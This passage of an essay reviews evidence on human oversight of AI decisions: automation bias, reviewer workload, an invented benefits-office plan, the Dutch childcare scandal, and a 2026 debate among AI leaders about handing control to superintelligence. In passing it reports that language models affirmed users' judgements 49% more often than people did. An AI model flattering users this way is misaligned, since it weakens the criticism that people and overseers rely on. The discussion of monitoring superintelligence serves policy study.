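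*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) found a similar problem in models that predict which of 25 conditions an intensive-care patient has. A common measure of calibration is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For a model that combined health records with chest X-rays, the gap was only about two percentage points. But among patients who had the condition being predicted, the gap averaged 49 points, and for one group of respiratory diseases it reached 92.

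Even a well-calibrated model can have a large gap of this kind. If 6% of patients have a condition and nothing in the data distinguishes them, the correct estimate is 6% for everyone, which is 94 points too low for those who have it. The model still treats these patients as clear cases, so they go unreviewed, just as they would with a poorly calibrated model. An organisation therefore has to check which errors reviewers never see, as well as whether the confidence scores are right on average.

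Referring uncertain patients did not make the remaining predictions more reliable. Across all patients, the model had a 74% chance of ranking someone with a condition above someone without it. When the researchers removed uncertain cases, the figure averaged 71% across the thresholds they tried. A standard recalibration method did not change this. Giving rare conditions more weight during training raised it to 76%, but the gains varied between conditions and were rarely statistically significant.

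Language models may also fail to refer cases when they should. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), annotators judged that a clinician would have deferred or asked for more information on 38 of 49 altered medical questions. The model declined to answer only five of those 38.

Better calibration won't help if the referral itself changes how people decide. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 American clinicians to treat patients who were short of breath. An AI predicted separately whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, which could occur in any combination. For some clinicians, the researchers used the known diagnoses to replace every wrong prediction with the message "the model defers to you", so referral was almost perfect by design. The table covers the predictions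 that were wrong or withheld.

| Arrangement | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction for a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, although they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. Those who had used similar tools before showed little of this effect, but they also tended to be older and were more often physicians. In a benefits office, it may be safer to give the reviewer the whole file without the system's partial conclusions.

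Selective attention has worked better in breast screening. In MASAI, the Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women mentioned earlier, AI software scored each mammogram for risk. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that mammograms with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores to two. About 90% went to one, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The programme found more cancers and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* adds that 12% fewer cancers appeared between screenings, which suggests that radiologists weren't missing more, though the difference was not statistically significant.

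The MASAI trial sorted mammograms by risk rather than uncertainty, and a radiologist still read every one. The trial is good evidence for giving some cases more human attention than others, but it did not test leaving any cases to AI alone.

### Time, authority and protection

The evidence on working conditions comes mostly from case histories, which show how oversight can fail without good conditions but not how much difference each condition makes. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

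In Australia, the Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices. Staff were responsible for checking the notices, but managers set targets for how many went out, and many staff processed them without a proper review. Giving staff more time per case would have achieved little while those targets remained. An organisation that wants staff to override automated decisions has to reward more than speed.

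Overseers also need authority over how a system is used, not only over individual cases. When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used.

Staff who override a system need more protection than a promise that they won't be punished. If they have to explain only their disagreements with the system, agreeing is less work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that they record reasons for both, and that the organisation check a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. When something goes wrong, the EDPS wants investigators to ask why the arrangement allowed the mistake, instead of just blaming the last person who could have stopped it.

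Overseers also need a job they can do and want to do. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to oversee an AI's marking of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Most began re-marking the answers themselves, then found that they couldn't finish and that the AI had saved them no work. Afterwards they preferred to focus on unusual answers and on students who might fail because of an AI error. Two of the four groups designed screens with no accept-or-reject choice for each answer, leaving only a button to finish the task.

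From these experiences, the researchers drew 12 points to consider when designing such work, including variety, a clear role, feedback, freedom to choose a method, contact with colleagues and a manageable load. They did not test whether applying these points helps people catch more errors.

A follow-up, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), put some of them into practice in a three-month study of eight university tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with statistics students. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. After two months, the researchers let them filter conversations, discuss interesting ones with each other and message students. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once in response to the tutors' comments.

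Tutors liked choosing which conversations to read and felt a stronger sense of community, but they still doubted that their work mattered. The researchers conclude that no interface can make up for the lack of a connection between overseers' comments and the system's behaviour. The study included only eight tutors, so it can't establish this in general, and it did not count the errors they caught. But an organisation can easily tell its reviewers what it changed because of their reports.

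### A plan for one benefits office

Suppose a benefits office receives 2,000 applications a month for a housing grant and wants to use AI to pay people sooner. The plan below is an invented example based on the evidence so far. It follows the three layers Gaube and colleagues propose: real-time oversight of single cases, systemic oversight of patterns, and compliance.

Each month, 100 randomly chosen applications go to caseworkers without going through the system. Of the other 1,900, the system pays the applicants it rates as clearly entitled, say 1,300, and passes the remaining 600 to caseworkers. It can't refuse anyone. Caseworkers see the whole file but not the system's recommendation, and the system has no access to their decision. If the decision and the recommendation differ, a second caseworker decides without knowing which came from the system.

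Caseworkers also receive 40 test files a month. These are closed cases with the names changed, for which the right answers were established independently. The system got half of them wrong. The test files go through the same steps as real applications but stop before payment, and caseworkers learn the right answers the next day.

| Who | What they check | What they record | What leads to a change |
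|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Every application the system does not pay | Decision, reasons and time spent | If they have less than 20 minutes per file, the office adds staff or pays small claims without review |
| Second caseworker | Disagreements between caseworker and system | Which view they upheld, by type of claimant | If the system loses most disagreements about one type of claimant, caseworkers take over all such applications |
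| Quality team | 100 automatic payments, 100 referred cases and the 100 cases handled without the system | Wrong payments and wrong refusals | If more than 3% of automatic payments in a quarter are wrong, the office requires higher confidence for payment |
| Data analyst | Test files, and the system's confidence compared with its accuracy | Hit rate, false-override rate and calibration for each type of claimant | If review introduces more errors than it corrects, the office changes the guidance, training or layout of files |
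| Compliance officer | Appeals, legal deadlines and differences between groups | Successful appeals, delays and wrong refusals by group | If one group suffers more wrong refusals for two quarters, the officer suspends the system for that group |

Caseworkers would spend roughly 300 hours a month at 20 minutes per file, with about 150 disagreements. The quality team would need another 150 hours at 30 minutes per case. Deciding all 2,000 applications by hand would take about 670 hours, so the system saves time, but checking it takes up much of the time saved.

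The test files show whether review corrects more errors than it introduces. Suppose the two-step review corrects 70% of the system's wrong recommendations and changes 10% of the right ones. If the system is wrong in 90 of the 600 referred cases, review corrects 63 errors and introduces 51, leaving 78 instead of 90. If review changed 15% of the right recommendations, it would introduce about 77 errors and leave about 104. The analyst uses a full year of test files because 20 files of each kind in a month are too few to distinguish 10% from 15%.

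Wrong payments will sometimes exceed the 3% limit by chance, which is acceptable because the response takes little effort and is easy to reverse. Withdrawing the system is a bigger step, so the office bases it on six months of results. By then the quality team will have re-examined about 600 cases handled without the system and 1,200 with it. The office withdraws the system if it can't rule out that the system has raised the error rate by more than four percentage points. It sets this limit before launch, when nobody has results to defend.

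In an emergency, the team leader can stop automatic payments the same day without asking anyone. Applications would take longer while the system was off, so the office needs staff it can call on at short notice. Managers don't count overrides or cases per hour in staff appraisals. The 100 cases a month that caseworkers handle without the system keep them in practice and provide the direct comparison that Amsterdam lacked during its pilot.

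## Does a human in the loop make AI accountable and democratic?

The invented benefits office judges its system mainly by error rates. An applicant it refuses may care more about whether anyone read her letter and who will answer for the refusal. Supporters of human oversight often claim that it makes decisions both better and more legitimate. The experiments and field studies tested the first claim. A decision is legitimate if the people affected have good reason to accept it even when they lose. Oversight might make decisions more legitimate without making them more accurate.

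A low hit rate doesn't refute the second claim, because a defendant could want a jury to try her even if a program made fewer mistakes. But the claim depends on facts about the overseer, such as whether he has time to listen and the power to change the outcome.

### The case for a human decision

One argument for keeping a human in the loop appeals to individual justice, the idea that an official should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this idea. Suppose a claimant missed a deadline because her father was dying. A risk model can assess her only by using patterns learned from others who missed deadlines. More data could allow comparison with a smaller group, but the assessment would still depend on what other people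 did.

Green explains that officials are supposed to treat everyone equally by following fixed rules and also to respond to each person's circumstances. These duties can conflict, and no objective formula balances them. The discretion that let Virginia judges show mercy to young defendants also let some of them treat Black and white defendants differently.

The argument is also harder to make about language models than about risk scores, because a language model can read the claimant's letter and take account of a circumstance that no rule mentions. If individual justice only required noticing what is unusual about a case, a person might no longer be necessary. The better reason for wanting a person is that someone then takes responsibility for making or refusing an exception.

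A second argument is that a person can answer for a decision and be challenged on it. According to In-Mind, people tend to assume that they can ask a human for an explanation, persuade them to reconsider and hold them accountable if something goes wrong. If these assumptions are true, they are good reasons to want a human overseer. But a reviewer who doesn't know why the system refused a claim can't explain the refusal, and one without authority can't reconsider it. A right to human review after the decision helps only people who use it. Green points out that many lack the knowledge or means to do so, and that the harm may be done before they get a remedy.

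The third argument comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. If a weapon selects its own target and kills a civilian, there may be nobody whom it would be fair to hold responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions that any autonomous system must meet to remain under human control:

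- Tracking: the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- Tracing: it is always possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

Neither condition requires a human in the loop. A benefits system could meet both without anyone approving each payment if it changes its decision when a claimant sends new medical evidence and a named official has accepted responsibility for its rules. A system may still fail the first condition if an employee spends only a second approving each refusal. *Meaningful human control over autonomous systems* extends the account to civilian uses such as self-driving cars, where a person often can't react in time.

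In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux describe a form of oversight that suits this account, which they call anticipatory. A person sets limits on what a deployed system may do, sees how it behaves and revises the limits. For example, someone might change the conditions under which a car brakes in an emergency, although nobody could intervene during the braking itself. Baum and Laux add that overseers in the right position also need the capacity, information and authority to use it.

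The tracing condition requires that responsibility lead back to somebody, but an organisation can meet it by naming whoever was closest to the decision.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system may absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She named the problem after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the plane. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left them with little practice at flying in such conditions.

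A 2018 crash in Arizona fits the idea fairly well. A self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. American accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also blamed Uber for assessing the risks badly, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She was at fault, but the company had given her a job at which people predictably fail, and she alone faced criminal punishment.

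Green sees the same shift in government. Agency leaders choose an algorithm and decide how staff will use it, but a rule that requires human oversight makes a relatively powerless employee look responsible for the result. Goldenfein (2026), in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, goes further and treats oversight rules as a management tool for distributing liability. He usefully distinguishes laws that treat the overseer as a final decision-maker, a system operator or an input in a supply chain, because each gives the person a different relationship to the organisation that controls the system. But his claim that studies consistently show no improvement in performance from human oversight is too strong, given what happened in Allegheny County and Colorado.

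One response is to match responsibility to power. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that the law should assign responsibility according to how each arrangement involves a person, and avoid making that person a scapegoat. By that standard, a caseworker is responsible for ignoring evidence in front of her, but if her manager gave her four seconds per file, most of the responsibility is the manager's.

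### Trust without grounds

A person's presence can also make people trust a system more than they should. A growing number of studies indicate that people are more comfortable with AI in high-stakes settings, such as hospital diagnosis, when a human is involved. In-Mind calls this evidence strong, in contrast to the limited evidence that oversight reduces risk. Even a purely symbolic human role may make people more comfortable because the process feels familiar, as a picture of a credit card does when someone pays by phone.

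These studies measure how people react to a human's presence, which is different from legitimacy. If doctors at the second hospital can't explain or change the program's plans, patients' greater trust is misplaced. A patient who believes a doctor has considered her case also has less reason to seek a second opinion, so the hospital may learn of fewer errors. These attitudes may change as people get used to AI, so they are a poor basis for permanent rules.

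Green argues that policymakers make a similar mistake. Because they assume someone will catch the errors, they feel safe adopting an algorithm they would otherwise reject. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court relied on judges' discretion to address its worries that a risk score was inaccurate and might violate due process. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that if judges may use a score only when it makes no difference, they have no reason to use it. If the score does influence sentences, judges' discretion doesn't remove the court's worries.

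He applies the same reasoning to guidance that expects reviewers to disagree with a system regularly. He argues that if an agency trusts an algorithm so little that it needs many overrides, the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it. This is persuasive when the algorithm is bad, but less so when it is good at part of a task and staff know which part it leaves out, as in Colorado, where the overrides were a sensible way to divide the work.

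### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

According to official inquiries, people made many of the most damaging decisions in the Dutch scandal that made Amsterdam so cautious about Smart Check, though it is often told as a story about an algorithm.

In 2020, the Dutch data-protection authority found that the country's tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications for risk and sent the riskiest to staff for a manual check. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The data-protection authority judged this unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the staff received no information about why an application had scored highly. The humans in the loop therefore could not see whether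 nationality had raised an applicant's score.

Much of the harm did not depend on the model. In the case that first exposed the scandal, an anti-fraud team suspected a childminding agency, and officials stopped payments to the agency's clients as a group before establishing what each family had done. Parents who sent in documents often could not find out what was still missing. The National Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the stopped payments had affected 232 families and called the treatment disproportionately harsh.

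*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee's report from December 2020, described an all-or-nothing approach to repayment. Parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare fees might have to return the entire benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed officials and ministers, but also the parliament that had passed a law with too little allowance for hardship, and the administrative courts that had upheld a strict reading of it. The highest of these courts, part of the Council of State, did not change its position until October 2019.

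At least one official recognised the injustice early. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser, wrote in a memo that the tax authority had acted wrongly in the childminding case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only during the inquiry in 2020.

The case counts heavily against the idea that a human decision is enough to ensure individual justice. Human officials handled the files and human judges heard the appeals, but the rules and the suspicion of fraud left them little room to consider a family's circumstances. Palmen had the understanding that an overseer needs but lacked the authority. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the whole organisation failed to track the reasons that should have changed its decisions, so adding another reviewer would probably have achieved little.

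The Dutch childcare benefits scandal fits the moral crumple zone less well. Political blame reached the government, which resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. That same month, prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. So many people had contributed that it was hard to hold any one of them fully responsible, and for years the parents suffered the consequences. Elish's account explains cases with an obvious person to blame, but a large bureaucracy can also avoid accountability because responsibility is spread across too many people.

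Pressure from outside the decision process finally worked. A lawyer for the parents, the ombudsman, journalists and a few members of parliament kept asking for files and explanations. This supports the case for institutional oversight, but the pressure took years to work.

### What could replace reliance on reviewers

Green proposes two stages of institutional oversight. First, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for a decision. It could not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, is poorly suited to the decision or can't be trusted, even with human oversight. The agency would also have to show evidence that the algorithm improves its staff's decisions and that the planned form of oversight works. Second, it would have to publish this justification and win approval through a democratic public review before using the algorithm.

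The first stage would take a large agency relatively little work. In the earlier example, an overseer's review lowers a system's error rate from 10% to 8.5%. For an 80% chance of showing that her review helps, at the usual standard of statistical significance, an agency would need about 3,700 cases with known right answers. If establishing each answer takes half an hour, that is 1,850 hours, or about a year's work for one person. But a small town may not have 3,700 cases, and a major software update could make the result out of date. Delay also leaves people subject to the existing process, which in Amsterdam meant caseworkers with biases of their own.

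Public approval is harder to design. Few voters will read a technical justification, and those who attend a hearing may not represent the people affected. Majority approval also offers limited protection to an unpopular minority. Dutch politicians demanded tougher action on benefit fraud after a widely publicised scandal in 2013 involving Bulgarian nationals. A parliament making such demands might well have approved the risk model. Green's first stage would have been the better safeguard, provided that someone independent checked whether using nationality violated fundamental rights.

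In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), Johann Laux assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. He borrows from democratic theory, in which elections, courts and the separation of powers exist partly because citizens shouldn't have to trust officials. His principles for oversight include requiring overseers to justify their decisions, limiting how long they serve, having them decide collectively, restricting their powers, and making their work transparent and open to legal challenge.

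In the benefits office, two caseworkers might have to agree on each refusal, rotate to other work after a year and give reasons that a tribunal could examine. Requiring two caseworkers to agree would roughly double the time spent on refusals, and it helps little if both share a blind spot. Rotation prevents overseers from becoming too comfortable with a system or its supplier, but it also removes them just as they learn how the system fails. An office could keep experienced staff on individual cases and rotate only the auditors.

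Isabella Banks (2026) thinks that both the research and the law focus too much on one person and one machine. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, she proposes a relational theory in which the quality of oversight depends on how the professionals who use a system relate to one another, to its developers, and to the people their decisions affect. Drawing on research by Pakarinen and Huising, she argues that professionals such as radiologists and police officers develop expertise by working with others, rather than carrying a fixed quantity of it from one workplace to another.

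A doctor who gets a confident answer from an AI system may not ask a colleague who would have disagreed. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did. She worries that professionals who get used to such agreement will become less willing to hear criticism. She wants professionals to help developers choose data, monitor models and fit systems to the work.

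The theory is consistent with the Colorado trial, where teams discussed each family, and with the tutors who lost interest because their comments seemed to change nothing, but neither study tested it directly. The main drawback of applying it is that it takes staff time, which may be the first thing an agency wants to save by buying AI. A small office may also have no access to the developers of a system that thousands of customers use. Good relationships don't guarantee good oversight either, since colleagues who get on well can share a prejudice, and a reviewer who works closely with a developer may become reluctant to report faults.

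All three proposals raise the question of who would oversee the institutions. New York made a city department responsible for its hiring law, but the department missed most of the potential problems that the state's Comptroller found in the same bias audits. In the Netherlands, courts that should have corrected the tax authority supported its approach for years. Adding another supervisor above each institution only repeats the problem, and a single final supervisor would need the most oversight of all. It is more realistic to have several bodies that can check one another and don't depend on the same people for their budgets and information. A tribunal can overturn a refusal, an auditor can examine thousands of them, and a newspaper can publish what both have missed. This arrangement is slow and sometimes duplicates work, but it doesn't depend on any one institution being reliable. Outsiders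 do need access to the records, which agencies often resist giving.

### Should people hand decisions to AI?

In November 2026 the leaders of large AI companies argued in public about whether better decisions would justify giving up human control to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported from unnamed sources that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to such systems, and in many cases should. By this reasoning, once AI is demonstrably better at preventing disasters or curing diseases, keeping people in charge becomes irrational, or even unethical.

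Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

Rival executives objected to the idea of a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." His colleague Dean Ball had already criticised what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will replace people as the driving force of society. In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share this view because they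 have "the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to "surrender human free will". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that gains in efficiency or security are never worth the loss of "legitimacy or self-determination". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority decided more efficiently, this would not justify giving up self-government. This is the purest form of the second claim for human oversight. Axios stood by Mills's article, which it had published, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address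 his earlier remarks.

His reply distinguished between letting AI govern, which he called "a terrible idea", and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that his view on the second was "mixed". He thought limits might be needed where AI builds its successors too autonomously or where people need time to adapt to losing their jobs. The distinction is clear for a cancer drug but much less clear for a benefits claim. Deciding whether a family qualifies for childcare benefit is a task that software can complete entirely, but it is also an exercise of state power over that family, so a government that delegates such tasks one at a time could hand over a great deal of governing.

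Altman had himself called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month, so the two men's stated positions are close. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that they repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with Amodei against the slogans. All of these companies sell systems that take over work from people, and Anthropic had listed its shares the week before, so each had a commercial reason to present itself as the defender of human control.

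On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity could show that a model had become more capable, but it would not show whether people could still oversee it.

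Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.
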